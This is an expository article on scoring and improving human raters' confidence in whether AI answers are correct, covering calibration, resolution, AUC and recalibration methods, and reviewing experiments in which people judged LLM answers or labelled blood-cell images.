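Suppose half of 100 AI answers are correct. A rater judges 50 answers "correct", of which 40 are correct, and the other 50 "wrong", of which 10 are correct. The rater is 80% confident in every verdict, and 80% of each kind of verdict are right. The rater's confidence that an answer is correct is therefore 80% for the answers judged "correct" and 20% for those judged "wrong".

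| | Confidence in the answer | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values | 80% and 20% | 80% only |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The rater is perfectly calibrated in both columns. They can tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance, but can't tell which of their verdicts are more likely to be mistaken. An organiser who keeps only the answers with the verdict "correct" will raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 80%. But the rater's confidence won't help an organiser choose 30 verdicts to double-check, because any 30 will contain six mistakes on average.

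With miscalibrated raters, the opposite can happen. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a rater can't tell which. The rater says 90% about 50 answers and 20% about the other 50, and 35 in each half are correct. Confidence in the answer has no resolution, and its AUC is 0.5. The rater's "correct" verdicts, held with 90% confidence, are right 35 times in 50, while the "wrong" verdicts, held with 80% confidence, are right only 15 times in 50. Confidence in the verdict therefore has a resolution of 0.04 and an AUC of 0.70. The rater seems to know which verdicts to trust only because most of the answers are correct and the rater is slightly more confident when agreeing with the AI.

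An AUC of 0.70 for a group of raters could thus mean that they can spot the AI's errors, that they have some idea of when they themselves are mistaken, or neither. Stating which kind of confidence was scored rules out some of these readings, and reporting the base rate and the raters' accuracy helps readers judge the rest. If the researchers kept each verdict with its confidence, they can report both versions of the AUC without collecting more data.

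Psychologists often study confidence in the verdict with a measure called meta-d′. The older measure d′ describes how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, and meta-d′ describes, in the same units, how well the observer's confidence separates right verdicts from mistaken ones. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, confidence is as informative about the verdicts as it would be for an ideal observer with the same d′. The calculation uses the order of the confidence ratings and not their values, so a rater who added ten points to every rating would keep the same ratio. The ratio therefore measures discrimination, and a rater with a ratio of 1 could still be far too confident. A published proposal for testing the human judges of AI debates nevertheless describes a ratio of 1 as "optimal calibration".

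### Three measures of discrimination

For raters A, B and C, we can compare resolution with two other measures that depend on whether higher confidence goes with correct answers.

To find the AUC, we pair every correct answer with every wrong one, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. B rates the correct answer higher in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs and lower in 16 × 6 = 96. The other 708 are ties, which count half, so B's AUC is (1,296 + 354)/2,100, or about 0.79. A's AUC is 0.5 because all of A's pairs are ties, and C's is 1 because C rates the correct answer higher in every pair.

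AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, we accept every answer rated above some threshold and plot the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. With a threshold between B's two ratings, we would accept 77% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for calibrated forecasts, two ROC curves cross as often as the corresponding Murphy curves, so the ROC curves of E and F also cross twice. The areas alone don't show these crossings. F's AUC is 0.789 and E's is 0.778, although the logarithmic score ranked E higher.

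The remaining measure is the gap between a rater's mean confidence in correct answers and their mean confidence in wrong ones. It comes from a way of splitting the Brier score that Yates proposed as an alternative to Murphy's:

Brier score = uncertainty term + variance of confidence + (mean confidence − base rate)² − 2 × covariance.

The five-term formula for binned ratings reduces to this when one bin covers the whole scale, so the analyst doesn't have to choose any bins. The covariance of confidence and correctness equals the gap multiplied by *b*(1 − *b*).

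| Rater | Mean confidence, correct answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers | Gap | Variance of confidence | (Mean − base rate)² | 2 × covariance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.0294 | 0.0121 | 0.084 | 0.1675 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0084 | 0.0256 | 0.084 | 0.16 |

Yates considers the covariance "the heart of forecasting skill", but it is the same for B and C even though only C separated the answers perfectly. C's gap is small because C used only a narrow part of the scale.

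B and C differ in the variance of their confidence. A rater with a gap of 0.20 on this set must have a variance of at least 0.2² × 0.21 = 0.0084. C has exactly this minimum, because C gave every correct answer one confidence rating and every wrong answer another. B's variance is 0.021 higher. Yates interprets this excess as a response to things unrelated to whether the answer is correct, so anyone who reports the gap should also report the excess variance.

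*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) regroups the formula into three nonnegative terms. They measure how far confidence and outcomes differ in spread, fall short of perfect correlation, and differ in mean. The correlation term is 0.073 for B and 0 for C, so all of C's loss comes from using the wrong numbers. But the term is also 0 for A, who has no discrimination, because the formula multiplies the shortfall in correlation by the spread of the ratings, which is 0 for A. The correlation term therefore can't serve as a measure of discrimination by itself.

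### Relabelling and the base rate

The three measures also change in different ways when a rater expresses the same opinions with different numbers, or when the AI system becomes more or less accurate.

| | Resolution | AUC | Gap in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater B | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Rater C | 0.21 | 1 | 0.20 |
| New numbers in the same order | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
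| Every *p* becomes 1 − *p* | unchanged | becomes 1 − AUC | changes sign |
| New base rate, same rating habits | changes | unchanged | unchanged |

Resolution depends only on which answers share a rating, so relabelling the ratings doesn't change it as long as different ratings stay different. The AUC also depends on the order of the ratings, and the gap depends on their values. If C said 100% and 0% instead of 60% and 40%, C's gap would rise from 0.20 to 1, though C would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration would raise B's gap only to 0.29. A calibrated rater's gap always equals resolution divided by the uncertainty term (0.06/0.21 for B), so the gap is a fair measure of discrimination once the ratings are calibrated.

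B's resolution also depends on the base rate. Suppose the share of correct answers rises from 70% to 95%, while B still gives a 95% rating to 77% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. B's AUC is still 0.79 and the gap is still 0.20, because both compare correct answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. But B's resolution falls from 0.06 to about 0.004. This is partly because the maximum is now only 0.0475, but B's share of the maximum also falls, from 29% to 8%. When nearly every answer is correct, even the ones B doubts are usually correct. The base rate affects B's calibration too, since the answers B rates at 60% would now be correct 84% of the time.

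The AUC is therefore better for comparing raters who judged sets with different base rates, provided that the errors were about equally hard to spot. A more accurate AI system may make subtler errors, however, and B might then give high ratings to more than 20% of them. This condition matters even more for confidence in the verdict, where the base rate is the rater's own accuracy and so differs between raters on the same set of answers. Resolution is more informative about a particular set, because it measures how much the ratings could improve on the base rate there. On the set with 95% correct answers, even perfectly recalibrated ratings from B would improve on the base rate's Brier score by only 0.004, which can't be inferred from B's AUC of 0.79 alone.

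## What experiments found about people's confidence in AI answers

Few experiments have asked people for the probability that an AI's answer is correct and then scored both the calibration and the resolution of their ratings. In the most detailed one, by Steyvers and colleagues, people's calibration varied with the type of question, but they were always poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

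### Judging an answer from its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, with 41, 39 and 42 participants in the United States. Two used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. The other used trivia questions answered by a model the researchers call GPT-4o, but list in their methods section as the smaller GPT-4o mini.

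The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

| Model and questions | AUC, people | AUC, model | ECE, people | ECE, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
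| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.264 | 0.104 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice | 0.602 | 0.746 | 0.291 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.141 |

The AUCs for people are averages of each participant's AUC. The ECEs are calculated for whole groups, because 40 ratings per person are too few for an individual ECE.

People could tell correct answers from wrong ones a little better than chance. Given one of each, participants favoured the correct one only about 59 or 60 times in 100 (an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60), compared with 75 to 78 times for the models. If nobody in a group of 40 could tell the difference, the group's average AUC would usually fall between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' figures are typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUCs for models' confidence on factual questions cluster between 0.70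 and 0.85.

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error came mainly from overconfidence in the AI. Many of their ratings were close to 100%, even where the AI was often wrong. Chance can't explain errors this large. Each group gave about 1,600 ratings, and even if we count each of the roughly 350 answers only once, a calibrated group would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance with ten equally filled bins. The typical participant may have been worse calibrated than the group, because participants' errors can cancel out when their ratings are pooled.

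On trivia, people were almost as well calibrated as the model, with an ECE of 0.165 compared with 0.141, but their AUC was no better than on the multiple-choice questions. Comparing only the ECEs would overstate how close people came to the model in judging GPT-4o's answers.

The AUC for people may be slightly too low. The paper's formula counts ties as zero instead of half. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, it would have lowered the AUC for people, who repeat round numbers, much more than for the models, whose probabilities rarely tie.

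Even an AUC of 0.59 doesn't show that people could check the answers. Participants saw only one answer to each question, so they could have reached this figure just by giving lower confidence on questions that looked hard.

Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were hardly better at judging the AI's answers. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half of the questions in a subject right had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups had almost the same ECE.

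After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's. When they chose a different one, the AI was right 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall, so they were somewhat more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. But their own choices in these cases were right only 33% of the time. Each question had four options, so participants who correctly rejected the AI's answer still had to find the right one among the other three.

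### The choice of questions

Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread fairly evenly over the range of the models' confidence, whereas a random sample would have contained many more answers about which the model was nearly certain. The AI was therefore less accurate on the selected questions than it normally was on these question banks, which affects how we should read the calibration results.

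GPT-4o answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but 63% of the 336 the researchers selected. A person who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated on the large sample and 22 points overconfident on the selected questions. Some of the participants' calibration error on trivia could therefore come from a reasonable estimate of GPT-4o's usual accuracy.

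This explanation works less well for the multiple-choice questions. Selection lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55%, but PaLM 2's only from 51% to 50%. People's ECE was 0.264 for GPT-3.5 and 0.291 for PaLM 2, so people would probably have been overconfident on ordinary MMLU questions too.

The selection didn't create the models' advantage in discrimination. On the full MMLU set, the AUC of the model's confidence was 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for PaLM 2, and on the large trivia sample it was 0.85 for GPT-4o. These figures are close to or higher than those for the selected questions. But nobody collected human ratings on an ordinary mix of questions, so we don't know whether people's AUC would also have been similar.

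The even spread also means that the model had low confidence in many of its wrong answers. An organiser who can see the model's confidence could flag those without a human rater. People would add more by catching errors the model makes with high confidence, but an AUC over all the questions doesn't show how well they do that.

### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

Steyvers and colleagues ran another set of experiments with 179 new participants. They instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

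Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data were about four times more likely if the true AUCs were equal than if they differed. Both AUCs were lower than the AUC with the default explanations, probably because the models expressed doubt or certainty as instructed, regardless of their actual confidence.

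Participants were also least confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure" and most confident when it wrote that it was "sure". The researchers used these ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept only ratings of explanations that said "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher.

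| Model | AUC, default explanations | AUC, matched wording | ECE, default explanations | ECE, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Both measures improved for all three models, but the table probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.649 and its ECE was 0.203, so the improvement was a little more than half of what the table shows. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People might trust the wording more once they had seen that it was informative.

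The instructions changed the arguments as well as the tone. When told to sound unsure about the colliding carts, GPT-3.5 suggested that the carts might not move in the same direction, and one short version ended by naming a different option as correct. Participants may have reacted to these bad arguments as well as to the expressed doubt. A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their default explanations in a more or less certain tone. With matched wording, the AUCs were 0.678 and 0.689, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the altered arguments.

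But people had not become better at checking answers, and the accuracy of the answers they chose themselves did not improve. They learned something about the model's confidence from the wording, and that was a better guide than their own judgment. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, wording that matches its confidence will make people more confident in that answer too.

The effect of expressions of doubt in AI answers depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou showed bilingual people trivia questions with the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. When the reply expressed doubt, participants were more likely to rely on it in Japanese than in English. They didn't state probabilities, so the experiment measured neither calibration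 nor discrimination. But it suggests that wording tuned to English speakers could leave Japanese speakers overconfident.

### Confidence after research

The participants in these experiments had only the AI's text and their own knowledge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people time to check the AI's answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, and each had two possible answers. GPT-4 answered about 75% of them correctly, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right.

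For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option without help. They updated these probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI. Half of the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

The participants chose the correct option 73% of the time with the research guidance and 74% of the time without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. Someone who always chose GPT-4's answer would have scored 75% without doing any research or telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

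Although the participants only matched this person's accuracy, they may still have had some discrimination, meaning some ability to spot GPT-4's errors, but not enough to gain from overruling it. An accuracy of 74% is about half a question below GPT-4's score of 36 out of 48. A participant with this accuracy who overruled GPT-4 on ten questions must have been right on nearly five of them. Choosing the ten at random would have made them right on only two or three, because one in four of GPT-4's answers was wrong.

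Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, including when the answer was wrong, though the increase was then smaller. The odds they gave GPT-4's answer rose by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. Participants who received the research guidance gained just as much confidence in wrong answers as the others did, and less in right ones.

This pattern suggests that people misjudged the evidence. A rater should multiply their odds that the AI is right by the probability of the evidence if the AI is right, divided by its probability if the AI is wrong. Over many wrong answers, the logarithm of this ratio can't be positive on average, so research that people weigh correctly should lower their average log-odds or leave them unchanged, whatever they believed beforehand. GPT-4 gave only twelve wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading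 search results may have contributed to the rise.

The participants' own accounts suggest a more general cause. Many grew more confident when they found nothing against GPT-4's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", although that answer was wrong. Someone who knows little about surgery or evidence law will often miss the relevant fact when searching, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Recchia and colleagues describe the result as confirmation bias. They also had experts review the research guidance for the twelve wrong answers. The experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct option.

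The paper reports neither a calibration score nor an AUC, so it gives only limited evidence about calibration and discrimination. Research widened the average difference in log-odds between right and wrong answers, which suggests better discrimination. But participants could produce the same widening by moving every rating further from 50%, without ranking the answers any better. Confidence in GPT-4 also rose while its success rate stayed at 75%. This would have improved calibration for participants who had trusted GPT-4 too little and worsened it for those who already trusted it too much. Without the success rate at each stated probability, we can't tell which effect was larger.

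### Studies with newer models

The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Few studies with newer systems report both calibration and discrimination for human raters, and most of the closest ones measured people's confidence in their own answers.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 people with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Participants answered questions themselves, could search the internet or consult AI tools, and rated their confidence. The researchers took the majority answer to each question and averaged the confidence of the people who gave it. On 952 test questions, the majority answer was correct 49.9% of the time, and this averaged confidence had an ECE of 0.158 and a Brier score of 0.253. The paper reports AUCs only for the AI.

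We can still estimate how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the published scores. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.250, slightly better than the participants did. The researchers also recalibrated the human ratings with a curve fitted to other questions, which lowered the score to 0.222. Siegert's method of subtracting scores then gives a reliability term of about 0.031 and a resolution of about 0.028, or 11% of the maximum. Even this resolution may overstate how well people can do this on similar questions, because the test mixed very easy and very hard sets. The majority was correct on 83% of one set and 12.5% of another, so people could have gained resolution by recognising which set was hard.

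Another weakness of the calibration figures is that the confidence scale, as in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, was not clearly a probability scale. Its lowest point was labeled "completely unsure", so some of the ECE may come from people who chose 0 when they were guessing.

In some of Xu and colleagues' questions, participants rated AI outputs directly. They read transcripts of an AI assistant's behaviour, judged whether it was suspicious, and rated their confidence in that verdict. The majority verdict was right 83%, 73% and 42% of the time on the three sets of transcripts, but the paper doesn't report people's calibration on these sets separately. GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUC of about 0.50 on these transcripts, so it was roughly no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Matching the model's wording to this confidence, as in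 the analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, would not have helped people spot its mistakes.

In other studies, people assessed answers they had produced with an AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. On average, they scored about 13 and overestimated their scores by four points. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, a news report on this research, adds that participants had low AUCs and were highly confident in both right and wrong answers. The overestimation persisted in a second study that paid people for accurate self-assessment.

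*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found a different pattern on a six-question test. People who had an AI assistant but none of the study's other aids underestimated their score by about half a question, and their average AUC was 0.70. People without AI underestimated theirs by about 0.9 of a question, and their average AUC was 0.75. The AUCs did not differ significantly between the study's groups. The two averages also exclude 127 of the 283 people in these groups, who had no AUC because they got every question right or every question wrong.

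Studies of people judging images have similar gaps. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports calibration error and resolution for each participant, but for their judgments of cells, not of the AI's answers. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports overconfidence and "resolution" (here, the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers) for models released as recently as July 2026. For people, it reports only a correlation across participants, which can show whether more confident people are more accurate but not whether each person is more confident when right.

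## What recalibration and training can repair

The participants in these experiments were often too confident in the AI's answers and poor at telling the correct ones from the wrong ones. An organiser with some trusted labels can correct the overconfidence by recalibrating the ratings without the raters' help, but better discrimination has to come from the raters.

### Replacing each rating with its success rate

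To recalibrate a rater, the organiser has the rater judge answers that already have trusted labels. For each probability the rater stated, the organiser works out what share of the answers given that probability were correct. Whenever the rater later states that probability, the organiser replaces it with that share.

| Rater | Replacements | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
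| A | 70% stays 70% | 0 stays 0 | 0 | 0.21 stays 0.21 |
| B | 95% → 90%, 60% → 40% | 0.0175 → 0 | 0.06 | 0.1675 → 0.15 |
| C | 60% → 100%, 40% → 0% | 0.16 → 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 → 0 |

Recalibration removes the reliability term and leaves resolution unchanged as long as different ratings stay different. It lowers resolution if it merges ratings with different success rates, and it can never raise it. Zhu and Ebert likewise tell weather forecasters that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

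Recalibration can change the AUC, because the AUC depends on the order of the confidence ratings. Rater D was right 80% of the time at a confidence of 60% and 70% of the time at 90%, so recalibration reverses the order. D's AUC rises from 0.43 to 0.57, while D's resolution stays at 0.0025 because the original ratings held the same information in reverse order.

The correction is less exact on new answers because the organiser has only estimated the success rates. By the same reasoning as for small samples, recalibrating *K* separate ratings with *N* labels leaves an average reliability term of about *Kv*/*N*, where *v* is the outcome variance. If B's true success rates are 90% and 40%, 100 labels leave a reliability term of about 0.003. With only 20 labels, it is about 0.0165, hardly better than B's original 0.0175. For a rater who uses ten different ratings and has 50 labels, it would be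 about 0.04, so recalibration would make the term worse if the rater's confidence was off by less than 20 points.

### A curve with two parameters

An organiser with few labels can fit one smooth curve to all the ratings instead of estimating a separate rate for each. The *linear-in-log-odds* (LLO) model turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected probability *f*(*p*) by the formula

ln[*f*(*p*)/(1 − *f*(*p*))] = *α* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *β*.

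The model raises the rater's odds to the power *α* and multiplies the result by *e* to the power *β*. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0, a rating of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). A rating of 99% becomes about 91%, and 50% stays the same. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.69, the odds double, so 50% becomes 67%.

This is the same log-odds line that the multilevel model fits for each rater, with slope *α* and intercept *β*. The rater's probabilities were too extreme if *α* is below 1 and too cautious if it is above 1. They were too low overall if *β* is positive and too high if it is negative. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes the same curve with different symbols and notes that it can capture many forms of miscalibration.

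For rater B, the fitted values are *α* ≈ 1.02 and *β* ≈ −0.82. B's ratings were about as extreme as they should have been, but they were consistently too favourable to the AI. For D, *α* is about −0.3. It is negative because D's higher ratings went with lower success rates. The ordinary fit fails for C because no finite *α* can turn 60% into 100%. The analyst would have to limit *α* or add a prior that favours moderate values.

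Two parameters suit a rater with few labelled answers because every label helps to estimate the whole curve, so even a rating the person has used only once gets a correction. With 50 labels and an outcome variance of 0.2, estimating the two parameters adds roughly 2 × 0.2/50 = 0.008 to the reliability term on new answers, compared with 0.04 for ten separate rates. The curve also keeps different ratings different and, if *α* is positive, in the same order. But it can't correct an error of another shape, such as a dip in accuracy at exactly 50%.

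Some raters need no correction, and *BRcal* (2024) describes software that checks for this first. It compares the fitted curve with the uncorrected ratings and penalises the curve for its two extra parameters. If the two were considered equally likely to be right beforehand, the check favours the curve only if it makes the observed outcomes more than *n* times as likely, where *n* is the number of labelled answers. The check reportedly gives sensible results with as few as 30 answers, but it can still miss real errors. On B's 100 answers, the curve makes the outcomes almost 90 times as likely, so the check would narrowly favour leaving B's ratings uncorrected.

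An even simpler correction, *temperature scaling*, fits only *α* and fixes *β* at 0. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) chose it partly because a single parameter is less likely to overfit a small set of labels. Temperature scaling would do little for B, whose problem is *β*. The best single *α* turns B's 95% into 88% and 60% into 57%, which removes only about a third of the reliability term.

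If a rater has too few labels to estimate even two parameters, a multilevel model can pull each rater's *α* and *β* toward the group's. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) lists several methods of this type and notes that, in general, *k* labels per unit determine only the first *k* moments of the underlying distribution. If each rater has one labelled answer at a given rating, we can estimate the group's average success rate but not how much raters differ, which takes at least two labelled answers from each rater at that rating.

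### Why the average of calibrated raters is underconfident

Organisers often average several raters' probabilities for the same answer. The average is usually miscalibrated, even if every rater is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of the AI's answers are correct, and two calibrated raters with independent errors each say either 80% or 20%. Two ratings of 80% are stronger evidence than one, but their average is still 80%.

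| Ratings | Share of answers | Average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

When both raters say 80%, the odds that the answer is correct are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average of their ratings is still 80%. Each rater alone has a Brier score of 0.16, the average scores 0.131, and the recalibrated average scores 0.118.

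The same thing happens, at least on average, whenever calibrated raters sometimes disagree. For a calibrated rater, the covariance between rating and outcome equals the variance of the ratings, so the average rating's covariance with the outcome is the average of the raters' variances. The average rating has a smaller variance than that, because averaging cancels some of the variation between raters. Because its covariance with the outcome is larger than its variance, the success rate rises by more than one point for each point of average confidence, and by about 1.5 points in the example. Raters who had the same information and always agreed would need no correction, so the organiser needs labelled answers to find out how strong the correction should be.

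Vote counts have a similar problem. Suppose that 70% of a large crowd judges each answer correctly. The majority is then always right, but someone who reads the share of votes as a probability will be only 70% confident. Singer and colleagues prove that vote shares become calibrated as a crowd grows only if the average rater is almost always right. Across 39 collections of human labels, they found that majority vote was underconfident. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rates and combines the votes accordingly, was overconfident, probably in part because it treats errors as independent, although many people can misjudge the same misleading item.

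In one collection, where ten people judged whether one sentence followed from another, majority vote had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9% and Dawid–Skene had 6.8%. Temperature scaling alone lowered majority vote's average ECE over the 39 collections only slightly, from 12.0% to 10.6%. When Singer and colleagues mixed in the probabilities from Dawid–Skene before scaling, the average fell to 8.5%.

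### Recalibration on a medical labelling platform

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration of both individuals and averages in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. The raters judged images of white blood cells, not AI outputs, but the platform, DiagnosUs, works much like a rating operation for AI answers. It mixes images that have trusted labels with unlabelled ones, gives raters feedback on the labelled images and pays the best performers.

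Only 20% of the images treated as unlabelled showed cancerous cells, and people tend to overlook things that rare. The researchers assigned 290 participants to four conditions. Participants gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability, and cancerous cells appeared in either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback.

In the probability conditions, the researchers fitted an LLO curve for each participant on the images with feedback and applied it to the rest. They then averaged nine randomly chosen judgments per image and, in one version, fitted a second curve to the averages. To count errors, they treated any probability above 50% as a judgment of "cancerous". A miss is a cancerous cell judged harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless cell judged cancerous.

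With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. Recalibrating each person raised misses to around 60% and cut false alarms to about 3%. Epping and colleagues call this a possible overcorrection and warn that individual curves are unstable with few labelled images. But only a fifth of the images showed cancerous cells, so the total error rate fell from roughly 17% to 14%. A person who can't identify rare cells well should seldom be more than 50% sure of having found one, so a 50% cut-off produces many misses.

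Averaging the individually recalibrated ratings did not fix this. The averages still missed about 55% of the cancerous cells and were badly underconfident. For example, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. After the second recalibration, the averages missed only about 9%, compared with 28% for the share of yes votes, and false alarms stayed near 3%.

ECE followed the same pattern. With either kind of feedback, the averages that had gone through both recalibrations had the lowest ECE, and the averages of individually recalibrated ratings had the highest. This fits the argument about averaging, since recalibrating individuals removes overconfidence that would otherwise partly offset the underconfidence that averaging produces. The researchers didn't test recalibrating only the averages, so the experiment can't show whether recalibrating individuals first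 was worth doing.

Raters who received feedback in which 50% of the cells were cancerous divided their errors more evenly between misses and false alarms. When only 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, averaging raters' probabilities missed far fewer cancerous cells than counting their yes-or-no votes, even without recalibration, because an estimate of 40% counts for more than a "no".

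Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the true labels. The networks largely reproduced the errors in their labels. With 20% feedback, the networks trained on the twice-recalibrated averages missed the fewest cancerous cells and had a far lower ECE than the others. But every kind of network was less well calibrated than the labels it learned from, so the networks still needed checking even when their labels were good.

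### Learning caution from an AI

Recalibration changes the numbers the organiser uses but doesn't make the rater less overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an attempt to make raters better calibrated. Its 300 novices also judged images of blood cells, not AI outputs. They first rated 100 cells and learned the true type after each one. For another 100 cells, they saw predictions from a model that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they rated new cells without help.

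Hegeman and colleagues showed three groups the same model's predictions in different forms. One group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious given the model's accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, over 80% of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only the words "blast" (a cancerous cell) or "non-blast". The researchers scored each participant using five bins.

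| Display | Reliability term, before | Reliability term, after | Resolution, before | Resolution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Categories only | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.052 |

Only the cautious display improved calibration, by an estimated 0.020. With five bins and about 100 ratings, chance alone adds roughly 0.01 to every group's reliability term, so it can't explain the difference between groups. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group with the cautious display, but this was not credibly more than in the other groups, because the 95% intervals for the differences included zero.

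In the successful group, the average *α* of the LLO curve rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring the small *β*, a participant with an *α* of 0.29 who said 95% would be right about 70% of the time, and one with an *α* of 0.55 about 83% of the time. The group's confidence was still too extreme, but much less so than before.

This improvement could have come from participants becoming more cautious about every cell, or from learning which cells are hard and lowering their confidence only there. The researchers' comparison of recalibrated ratings, which removes the effect of general caution, points to caution about every cell. The recalibrated ratings spread apart only slightly, and about equally in all three groups, including the one that never saw a probability.

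The cautious display worked for people who started out too extreme, but it might harm raters who are already too cautious. The test also took place in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

### Whether training can improve discrimination

Training could in principle do more than recalibration, because it may help raters notice things they would otherwise miss. In the blood-cell study, all three groups classified cells more accurately by the end, with gains of about 3 to 4 percentage points. They got better at telling the cells apart, which is a separate skill from judging how confident to be in an answer. Studying physics should likewise make a rater better at spotting an AI's mistakes in physics.

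Teaching people which of their own verdicts to trust seems harder. *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning* reports that people got better at a visual task and more confident as they practised, but their confidence separated right from wrong judgments about as well as before. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran two experiments with 518 people and gave about half of them feedback after every trial. The feedback reduced bias but improved neither their performance nor their ability to tell their right responses from wrong ones.

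Some evidence, however, suggests that feedback can improve resolution. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites a 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, whose title states that performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* reports that feedback on people's confidence ratings, and not just on their answers, made their confidence more informative relative to their skill at the task. The participants also became more confident, which could have distorted this measure, but simulations showed that a general rise in confidence would have lowered their scores on it.

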